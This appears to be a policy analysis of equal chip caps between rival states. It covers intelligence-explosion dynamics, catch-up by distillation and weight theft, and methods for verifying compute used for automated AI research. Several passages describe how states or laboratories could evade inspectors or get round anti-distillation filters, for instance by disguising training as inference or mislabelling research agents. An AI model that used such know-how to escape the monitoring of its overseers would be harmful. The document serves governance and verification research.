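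The generation time determines how many rounds behind State B is when it lags by six months. Suppose each round takes three months and improves software by a factor of about 1.6, which matches a doubling every 4.5 months. State B is then two rounds behind, and the ratio between the two states' software levels is 2.5. If State A could finish each round in one month with the same gain, State B would be six rounds behind and the ratio would be 16. With two-week rounds, it would be about 400. A minimum generation time therefore also limits the gap, as long as the gain per round does not keep growing.

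Ord describes a plausible sequence of phases for an intelligence explosion. Progress is exponential while people do the research, faster than exponential while automation shortens each round of research, exponential again at machine speed, and then slower as software nears a limit. If State B goes through the same phases six months after State A, the ratio of A's level to B's is steady in the first phase, grows in the second, settles at a higher level in the third and falls towards 1 in the last. Two equally capped states could therefore diverge and then converge under the same treaty.

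Forethought tested whether the need to train new models from scratch would change its results, and it barely did. In the test, a developer spends some of its software gains on shortening training runs so that training keeps up with the rest of research. But runs can become as short as progress requires, so the test does not address Ord's floor on their length. A chip cap makes that floor more likely to matter, because a state cannot buy extra hardware to finish a run sooner. It can only use less compute for each run or take chips from something else.

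Ord's analysis also implies that measuring r over a short range can neither confirm nor rule out runaway growth, which depends on how returns behave over the whole course of improvement. If negotiators found that r was 1.2 this year, they would have some evidence that the gap would widen next year, but little about the year after.

### How large a software-only acceleration could be

Forethought simulates what happens after a developer deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation assumes that compute stays constant and that no one pauses for safety checks or legal review. Across many runs with different inputs, there is about a 60 percent chance that the developer would make more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Progress is measured in years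 at the recent pace, when both compute and software were growing. Thirty years of progress in one year would need a new paradigm.

Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. If that gain were spread evenly over twelve months, a state six months behind would be at a disadvantage of about 32 to 1. If ten years of progress took one year, the disadvantage would be 100,000 to 1.

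The evidence for these inputs is thin. Five researchers surveyed about the initial jump in the pace of progress gave answers from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole. Forethought's simple economic model gives 15 times for software alone. Forethought set its median at 8 partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. It advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The simulations also assume a σ of exactly 1, the top of Davidson's range.

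### The ceiling, and what it does to a late follower

Software cannot improve for ever on fixed chips. Chan and colleagues say that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and that no one knows how much progress is possible before then. Forethought guesses that software would still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limit when AI research is fully automated. Part of this range comes from comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 operations, and Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, a gap of about four orders of magnitude. Allowing for uncertainty, it puts this part at two to six.

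The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from ways a learning system could beat the brain. People see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time learning things unrelated to AI research, and can share what they know only through language. Forethought estimates a gain for each of these factors and lowers the top of the range because some gains may overlap. Past efficiency gains offer little support for an estimate this large. The largest that Forethought cites is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model equal to GPT-2.

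A ceiling on software quality helps a late follower. Suppose, in the top row of the two-state table, that software quality can rise a thousandfold and then stops. State A reaches the limit just before month 18, when its software is about 86 times as good as State B's. State B draws level six months later. Before then, State A's software is more than ten times as good for about seven months. A follower that automated two years after State A would face the full thousandfold gap for six months before it began. A low ceiling helps followers most. If Epoch AI's researchers are right that a software-only acceleration would end before a tenfold gain, the ratio from that acceleration could never reach ten, however late State B started.

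Progress would probably slow gradually. Forethought assumes that returns fall by the same amount with every doubling of software and reach zero at the ceiling. Starting from the median estimate of 1.2, returns would drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Starting from 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, that would happen after almost three-quarters of them. At the median, most of the improvement would therefore happen while progress was slowing and the ratio between the two states was tending to shrink. Forethought warns that its assumption could be badly wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse early or hold up until software was almost at the ceiling.

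State B catches up only if both states face the same limit. Ord distinguishes limits that everyone would share, such as the best that any silicon chip can do, from limits that depend on the developer's approach, its training data or the weaknesses of the AI system it started with. Two states with equal chips have the same hardware limit, but State B's methods might not take it as far as State A's, and a state that stalled at a lower level could stay behind indefinitely.

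The ceiling could also hide a difference in breakout time. After both states' models had stopped improving, State A could keep finding the kind of algorithm that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which helps only with more training compute. If the treaty collapsed and both states added chips, State A's models would improve much faster than State B's from the first new data centre onwards.

### Is a large software lead decisive?

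A tenfold lead in software would defeat the purpose of an equal cap. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, it would add about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A 1.8-fold lead would add about 4 points.

It is much less clear whether 15 points would decide a conflict. Ord shows that such comparisons depend heavily on the scale. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. He also notes that even unlimited effective compute might not help much with tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, since recent progress has relied heavily on training with tasks whose answers can. State A could have a tenfold lead in software and still get only slightly better advice on diplomacy or military strategy.

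The lead also has to last long enough for State A to use it. Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman in mathematics or computer hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in hacking, where State A could use a new capability as soon as its model had it. New weapons, materials or medicines would take longer, because scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation do not speed up as much as software does. If its lead closed within a year, State A might have designed a better weapon but built very few of them.

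Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If advanced AI makes economic growth accelerate, a country that starts ahead gets further ahead. Growth could also turn a temporary lead in software into a permanent advantage, because the factories and robots State A built while it led would still be there after State B's software caught up. A chip cap limits only part of that growth, since it does not restrict most of what an economy produces. The argument sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

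Ord expects automated research to make winner-take-all competition more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. In the example with the thousandfold ceiling, State B would equal State A if it waited until month 24. At month 12, however, State A's software would be almost five times as good and the ratio would be rising, and State B could not know that a ceiling existed. But it would know that acting would be harder three months later.

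## Can the state that is behind keep up by copying?

The two-state calculations assumed that State B learns nothing from State A, but real followers learn a lot from leaders. Most of the evidence about how much they learn comes from the rivalry between the United States and China.

### Seven months behind on a sixteenth of the compute

On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, August 2026) puts the lag at around eight months for Chinese and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's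 *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap had "effectively closed". Part of its evidence, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, is that the top Anthropic model led by just 2.7 percent in March. That lead is a difference in scores, and even a small one can take months to make up.

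All the estimates in months measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If China lost access to American models tomorrow, its backward-looking gap would still be seven months that day, but its forward-looking gap would probably be longer.

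Seven months is a small gap given the difference in hardware. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described how the Institute for Progress accounts for it. The institute starts from the compute of leading US laboratories, which is roughly 16 times that of Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that China recovers about 6.5 months, or half the lead, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. There is little direct evidence for this estimate, so the institute relies on cases such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

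Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so these figures imply about 3.25 months of lead per doubling. At that rate, 6.5 months equals two doublings, which explains why 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI policy, likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the observed gap, but perhaps only because Epoch dates models by public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and a ChinaTalk writer guesses that this adds two months to the real lead. If the real gap is nine months, distillation and everything else that helps China have made up only four of the 13 months. Khan, of the Institute for Progress report, also estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap could almost double without distillation,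 though this may be the institute's calculation again, not an independent estimate.

A calculation from different data gives a broadly similar answer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in 8 to 12 months. The trend presumably reflects past copying, so the comparable figure is the observed seven months.

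An equal chip cap would remove the cause of the 13-month lead, but the 6.5-month gain from distillation would not carry over. If distillation were still worth four times as many chips, a follower with equal chips would be 6.5 months ahead of the state it was copying, and copying alone could hardly achieve that. Copying helps less as the gap closes, as diffusion does in Gan's model.

### What distillation passes on

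To distil a model, a developer prompts it many times and trains another model on its outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with several smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The largest, nearly as big as R1, scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3 for R1, and 62.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5. A model about a twenty-fifth of R1's size scored 83.9 percent on the mathematics test but only 33.8 percent on the science questions.

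The saving in pre-training compute also varied by subject, from several-fold for matching a given science score to orders of magnitude for matching a mathematics score. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The Institute for Progress's fourfold estimate is within that range, but both estimates rely partly on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weak evidence.

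Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that outputs from a frontier model mostly give a new model a good start in reasoning, and that losing them would not slow Chinese laboratories substantially. The main doubt concerns reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training). Estimates quoted by Qian, of the Oxford institute GovAI, show post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, growing from about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026. A follower that trains on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit without running all the attempts. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cautions that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning itself. Epoch likewise expects followers to need their own training environments and large reinforcement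 learning runs.

Chinese companies clearly think the outputs of Anthropic's models are worth having. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, by Anthropic's account, three of them had used more than 24,000 accounts to gather over 16 million exchanges with the models. A later Anthropic report attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms. But ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation can close the gap but that "it will be difficult to truly surpass" the leader this way. He acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind.

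The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a distilled model's capabilities depend on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much compute is available for training. An equal cap would therefore make copying more productive for a state that now has far fewer chips than its rival, since that state could train larger models on the same stolen outputs.

State B cannot distil a model that State A never sells, because nobody outside the laboratory can prompt it. State B could still distil the weaker models that State A does sell, which State A's internal AI researcher would have helped to build. State B would then get some of that researcher's past results, months late, but could not run the researcher itself.

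### Ideas, people and practice problems

A follower can also copy the methods behind a model. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch suggests that competitors learn from a successful release that an idea works, so they pursue work they might otherwise have considered too risky.

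Under a chip cap, knowing which method worked for the leader saves the follower experiment compute. The leader may have run dozens of failed experiments before finding that method, and the follower can skip most of them. The follower still has to make the method work in its own system and then train a model, which Epoch puts at about three months. Copying has not removed the need for research so far. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

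Researchers carry ideas with them when they change employers, but few Chinese researchers in the US return to China. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to Qian. Ideas also flow from China to the US, since American laboratories read Chinese papers and can examine Chinese open-weight models.

If State A kept its best research model internal, State B could still learn methods from State A's papers and departing employees, but it would lose the signal that a release provides. If agents do most of the work and humans see only summaries, fewer people could also understand each discovery, but there is no evidence yet on how much this would matter.

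A follower can also buy training material after the leader has paid for its development. Specialist suppliers sell reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits a few months and buys the same environments and data as the other for a tenth of the price. The one that waits gets the same training results and can spend the savings elsewhere.

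Buying practice tasks late would save State B money that it could not spend on more chips under a cap, but the purchase would still give it tasks that its own staff had not thought of. Suppliers could keep selling these tasks even if State A never released its best model. But if State A's automated researchers wrote the tasks themselves, State B would have no supplier to buy from.

### Copying a method and obtaining the researcher

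If State B copies an algorithm, it catches up by one improvement, but State A's researchers will find the next one and State B will have to copy that too. If it obtains the automated researcher, State B can run it on its own chips and make the next improvement without waiting for State A.

Under Tadepalli's formula, if State B's AI can do half of all research tasks, copying a method that doubles its automated researchers per chip would raise its research capacity by only about 3 percent. Obtaining a model that can do 90 percent of the tasks would raise that capacity about twelvefold, even with no more copies per chip.

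The surest way to obtain the automated researcher is to steal its weights, the parameters that make up the trained model. In the previous section's example, when automation is nearly complete, State A runs two researchers per chip for a total of 204,000, while State B runs one per chip for a total of 101,000. If State B stole State A's model and ran it as efficiently, its total would rise to 201,000, and the labour gap would quickly almost disappear. Keeping the model internal would not prevent this. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US government develop security guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility.

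State B would still be at a disadvantage after stealing State A's weights. It would have to rebuild the training code, data and environments before it could improve the stolen model as fast as State A could, and the weights would become outdated as State A trained better models. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have a similar worry about distillation, suggesting that AI that builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have.

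Distillation might still pass on an automated researcher's engineering skill. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure came from a MiniMax campaign aimed at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. A student model can check copied code by running it and then improve by reinforcement learning. Judgement about which experiment to run next can't be checked this way, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were worst at it. A follower could therefore copy much of a leader's coding ability and still lack this judgement, the part of research the leader had found hardest to automate.

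State B could also rent the automated researcher from State A. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research. A rented model runs on the seller's chips, so its labour does not count against the buyer's cap. Suppose State A used 20,000 of its 100,000 research chips to sell model access to State B's laboratories. State A's total would fall to 164,000 and State B's would rise to 141,000, cutting State A's lead from about twofold to 16 percent, though State A could stop selling access at any time.

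### When the leader stops selling

American companies have started to restrict what followers can learn from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so some of the drop it reports might be distillers hiding better. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its measures, and the measures may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

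Even a 90 percent cut in the number of tokens collected might leave enough to copy from. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90 percent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, and a 99 percent cut with 1 billion. Tokens without the reasoning probably teach a student model less, but ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and students trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. In coding, users can still see the model's actions when its reasoning is hidden.

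In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that the gap might grow to nine months. Defences against distillation and US rules on renting chips abroad had tightened at about the same time, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much is due to lost access to model outputs and how much to lost compute.

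Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed both channels. The company competes with the Chinese laboratories and is lobbying for these policies. The bottom of its range is close to the 13 months the Institute for Progress expects from compute alone, but reaching the top would require the hardware gap to grow or automated research to compound the lead. Under an equal cap, only the second could happen.

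Delaying releases slows a follower that depends on them. ChinaTalk argues that if copying is worth about six months to China and American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material, so the balance might not change much. This assumes that the leader's internal progress does not speed up. If automated research sped it up, the same delay would hide a growing lead. In the accelerating case of the two-state model, a three-month delay would leave State A's internal software 1.6 times as good as its newest product at month 3, and 4.2 times as good at month 15.

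A chip cap would also give State A a stronger reason to keep its best model to itself, because it could not add chips to make up for those serving customers. The more research each chip can do, the more research State A gives up by selling access, so it might stop selling when access would help State B most. State B would then have to rely on theft, its own research and whatever State A's scientists chose to publish, unless the treaty required them to publish everything.

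## Could inspectors tell how much compute goes to automated research?

If State A kept its best automated researcher to itself, State B would want to know how many chips were running it, but inspectors could not learn this by counting State A's chips. Under a cap of one million chips, inspectors who found one million in State A's data centres would report full compliance, whether 20,000 or 500,000 of them were doing AI research.

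Inspectors could measure a stock of chips by its operations per second, its memory and the connections between devices, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief. They would find it much harder to see what the chips are doing. Suppose a customer asks a model to find a bug in a shop's website, and a researcher asks the same model to find a bug in a training program. In both cases the chips use the same weights to read and write text. Only the text differs, and sometimes inspectors couldn't tell what the work is for even from the text, since code that speeds up a weather simulation may also speed up AI training.

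According to the UN brief, it is possible, or soon will be, to verify how a state divides its compute between training and inference. That division counts automated researchers as inference, along with chatbots. Proposals to limit automated research need a finer division. The Institute for Progress, for instance, suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and encouraging developers to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. To apply a threshold on research compute, a regulator would first have to distinguish that compute from the rest.

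### From chip counts to code

Inspectors could examine a data centre at several levels, which become more intrusive further down the table.

| What inspectors examine | What they learn | What this reveals about automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | How many chips a site holds | The most researchers the site could run |
| Electric current and power | Whether chips are training, running a model or doing something else | Signs of experiments, but not the purpose of inference |
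| Network traffic | How much data moves, and whether it matches declared work | Whether the site could train large models |
| Workload records | Which model ran, when and on which chips | Chip-hours used by a known research model |
| Code, prompts and outputs | What people asked the model to do | The research itself |

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to establish where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server. The remote method needs more secure chips, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret identifying key could fake its location. Satellites can monitor large sites without permission, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking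 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, uses optical images to follow their construction and operation. These methods give State B only an upper limit on State A's automated research. If each chip can run one researcher-equivalent, a million chips could run at most a million automated researchers, but State A might be running a tenth of that or none.

Electrical measurements reveal more about what chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe to take 930 five-second recordings of chips running 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stands out mainly because it includes a step that updates the model's parameters, which inference lacks. They then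 disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise with a detector hardened against the others. The detector caught training at least 99 percent of the time for three of the four. The fourth matters most, because a state that wanted to cheat would look for the disguise that worked best. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to Nvidia's H200 chip.

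For automated research, these methods have a more basic limit. An AI agent that plans experiments is running inference, so even a perfect detector would not tell inspectors what the inference was for. The experiments are easier to spot, because testing a change to a model usually involves some training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge, and that governance of inference compute lacks a comprehensive framework.

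Limits on network speed could stop a site from training large models, and inspectors wouldn't need to read its code. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. If each group could send only 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to leave the group. Ordinary large-scale training exchanges updates constantly. Developers could compress the updates or send them less often, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

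The same limit would hardly affect automated researchers. At about four bytes per token, 10 megabytes a second is enough to carry the output of roughly 430,000 researchers each writing half a million tokens a day, far more researchers than 128 chips could run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a timestamped digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This could expose undeclared work on known chips. The proposal does not cover whether the declared work is allowed or whether the state has chips elsewhere.

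Workload records are the first level at which inspectors could count automated researchers directly. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a record of what its chips do, inspectors check part of it by re-running declared jobs, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A small random sample can be enough to detect widespread falsification. If inspectors re-ran one job in a hundred, a state that had falsified 100 jobs would have a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, and one that had falsified 500 would have less than a 1 percent chance.

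Inspections precise enough to rule out a forbidden training run may still miss a great deal of automated research. Suppose inspectors can account for 95 percent of the work done by a million chips. The other 5 percent is equivalent to the work of 50,000 chips, which would need about five and a half years to complete a training run of 100 million chip-days. Used for inference, with one automated researcher per chip, they could run 50,000 researchers, fifty times State B's human workforce.

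Records also have to identify the model that ran. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, can certify that a particular model produced a particular output. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that cloud companies could meet a legal requirement to provide such certificates within two to three years, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents offering them. The certificates would help inspectors if State A used one model for research and another for customers. If it used the same model for both, inspectors would know which model had run but not what it was used for.

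*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, goes further, describing a system that would trace every pass of data through a model to the chip and the time, and check that only approved models were running for permitted purposes. Its author expects that aggregate figures, such as the share of compute used for training, would not be enough. Checking purposes requires a person or program to read the prompts and outputs, which contain customers' private data and the developer's research secrets.

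Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of a mutually trusted AI system that examines sensitive material and reveals only the result. Such a system could read a data centre's prompts and report only the share that concerned AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI to classify their own research work, so part of the technology exists, but each company controls both its classifier and its logs. Two rival states would have to agree on a classifier that neither could have tampered with.

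A state that did not trust any of these methods could ask for one of the two cruder fallbacks that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes: full visibility of every workload, or switching the chips off while inspectors from rival states confirm that they have no power. Switching the chips off would certainly stop them from running automated researchers, but also from serving customers, which would make restraint much more expensive.

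### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart's study has three main goals: locating chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the model a state submits for testing is the real one. Automated research falls mostly outside these goals. They consider inference difficult to monitor because doing so requires knowing about every running copy of a model. One approach they consider promising is to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and watch that data centre closely.

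*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that no data centres or large scattered collections of chips remain hidden. The paper draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of evidence.

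The study's technical layers of verification are security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, and a state trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them at once. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A hundred thousand automated researchers would normally exceed that scale, but a few hundred might not.

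Both studies conclude that inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes could start now, but that most technical methods need more research. Scher and Thiergart think limits on network speed need only minor changes to existing technology, and that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they consider need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The missing pieces include tamper-proof enclosures, small computing clusters that both sides trust for re-running jobs, and reliable estimates of how much power a given job should use. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that investing in this research now would make later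 agreements cheaper and reduce security concerns about them.

The verification layers that are ready depend on people, and automation may weaken them. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. To hide a programme of 5,000 human researchers, a state needs all of them to stay silent, but it could run 100,000 automated researchers with a few dozen engineers, whom it might choose for their loyalty. Interviews would be less useful for the same reason. However, AI agents leave extensive logs, which could make up for the missing witnesses if inspectors had access to them.

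### Separate data centres for research

Plan A reduces the problem by fixing in advance where each kind of work may happen. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the US and China would divide their monitored data centres into two types.

Inference data centres would run only approved models. They would accept requests from anyone but release only verified model outputs. They would host chatbots, most AI agents and the models that control robots. Research data centres would host training runs and experiments, and both governments' auditors could see what happened inside. Any AI that does AI research would have to run in a research centre, because it needs direct access to the chips that run its experiments. Plan A puts these research AIs on a cluster that auditors have verified as inference-only, under tighter security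 than other AI.

Inspectors would measure State A's automated research by adding up the chip-hours that research agents used in its research centres. They would no longer have to infer the purpose of each calculation from outside. They would still need to know how many researcher-equivalents each chip provides, because 100,000 chips could provide 100,000 in one state and 200,000 in the other. Auditors who could see the code and test the models could also estimate this.

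A state could still ask an approved model in an inference centre to do AI research. It could label its own research agents as a customer service, route the work through a company that looked like any other customer, or break the research into pieces that resembled ordinary programming. Under Plan A, inference centres would have to keep records of high-risk uses, and would allow private use without records only for models behind the frontier. Hidden research agents would either leave records or be weaker than the best available.

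These hidden researchers would also have no chips for experiments. They could suggest ideas and write code, but to test anything, a person would have to carry the work to a research centre, where the experiment would show up in the records. By Tadepalli's formula, they would add far less if the weaker AI could do only half of all research tasks than if it could do nearly all of them, so their contribution depends heavily on how far the unrecorded models are behind the frontier. Inspectors might catch some of this by training approved models to refuse AI research. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make today's systems refuse to violate international agreements after a few years' work, but that doing the same with future systems may be extremely difficult. A model would also have to distinguish AI research from the ordinary software work that makes up much of its paid use.

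Separating research centres from inference centres does not remove the overhang. If the agreement failed, State A could run its research agents on the chips in its inference centres almost at once, because those chips already run models. Network limits would make it slower to convert the chips to training, but agents that exchange only text could work within those limits. Two states with equal research centres and unequal inference centres would therefore have different breakout times.

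The monitoring equipment does not exist yet either. Astral Codex Ten reports that it would take one to two years to get ready, which is more optimistic than either verification study is about most methods. The blog's author helped with the scenario and has recommended grants to organisations that are developing the technology. Plan A needs less monitoring technology than some other schemes because it also relies on physical access and separate buildings.

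### What the parties could report about themselves

Governments could also ask developers to report how automated their research is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, ranging from scores on research benchmarks to lists of what AI agents may do without human approval.

The most relevant measure for a chip cap is how a developer splits its compute among initial training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to outside users. If internal inference grows relative to outside service, AI is probably doing more of the developer's research. Developers already track their compute closely, so the main work would be sorting it into categories. One program could label jobs as staff submit them, and another could label the logs of internal agents. Developers would be reluctant to share the results because they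 would show competitors how much compute each developer has and how productively it uses it.

The capital share is

compute spending on research ÷ total research spending.

The capital share of research spending is the fraction that goes to compute rather than researchers. At a company that can buy more chips, it should rise as machines replace people. Under a cap, it would be a poor guide to how much compute goes to automated research. Suppose a state spends $9 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on researchers, a capital share of 90 percent. If it moves a third of its research chips from experiments to automated researchers, the share stays at 90 percent, because both uses count as compute. Even if it dismissed every researcher, the share would rise by only ten percentage points.

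A falling number of human researchers might be another sign of automation, and outsiders can follow hiring on sites such as LinkedIn. But until automation is complete, each researcher may become more valuable by directing more AI work, so headcount could hold steady or even rise for years. Chan, Padarath and colleagues caution that many of their indicators show automation only after it has happened. They also warn that AI could do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as choosing its direction, still limited the pace. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically and barely change the indicators.

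Developers would collect most of these figures themselves, and might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. Under a treaty, their own government might help them understate it. Suppose State A has 400,000 chips serving customers and 100,000 running automated researchers, and reports all 500,000 as customer service. Inspectors could check the claim against sales, since State A would be reporting 25 percent more service than its customers were using. That check would fail if a state gave AI to its own ministries for free, because there would be no invoices. A state could also understate its research without lying by defining research narrowly, so that agents improving data-centre software counted as maintenance.

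A state that trailed in automation might instead exaggerate its progress, to persuade a rival that it would gain little by leaving the treaty. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the figures or collect them using standard methods. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do such work inside a developer, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A company would probably resist inspectors from a rival state much more strongly.

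### What hidden chips could do

Every method so far applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Plan A estimates that the US and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from firms such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC would lead to many of the others. A state might keep the remaining 1.5 percent for a secret project. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

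In theory, 1.5 percent of a developer's chips could run 300,000 automated researchers, by the same token arithmetic that gave twenty million for OpenAI. At one researcher per chip, which is closer to what OpenAI's spending suggests, they could run about 7,000, still more than most AI companies employ in research. It is not obvious why so many researchers would need more than a decade.

The headcount is based on every hidden chip running a researcher, which would leave none for experiments or training. Suppose a state under a cap of one million chips hides 15,000 more. If it follows the formula for dividing research chips and gives two-thirds of them to experiments, it has 10,000 chips for experiments and 5,000 automated researchers. Both figures are 1.5 percent of what a programme using all one million chips would have, so research effort is also 1.5 percent as large, however easily labour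 replaces experiments. Under Gan's square-root rule, the secret project would progress about 12 percent as fast and would need about eight years to match one year of the larger programme.

Training is an even tighter limit. In the breakout example from the first section, State B needed 1,000 days of one million chips to train a forbidden system. With 15,000 chips, the same run would take 183 years. The project would do better to wait for software to improve before starting. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year and the project waits t years, the total time in years is

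t + 183 ÷ g^t.

The table shows the shortest total time for different rates of software progress, if the project gives all its chips to the run once it begins.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Shortest time to the forbidden system |
|---|---|
| None | 183 years |
| 1.5-fold | 13 years |
| 2-fold | 8.4 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years |

Ten years corresponds to a fall of about 1.75-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill put recent software progress at threefold a year, which would cut the time almost by half. The example's inputs are invented, so it cannot confirm or refute the Plan A estimate, but it shows that the assumed rate of software progress matters most. Moving from twofold to threefold progress shortens the time by 2.7 years, whereas hiding 5 percent of the chips instead of 1.5 percent would shorten the twofold case by only 1.7 years.

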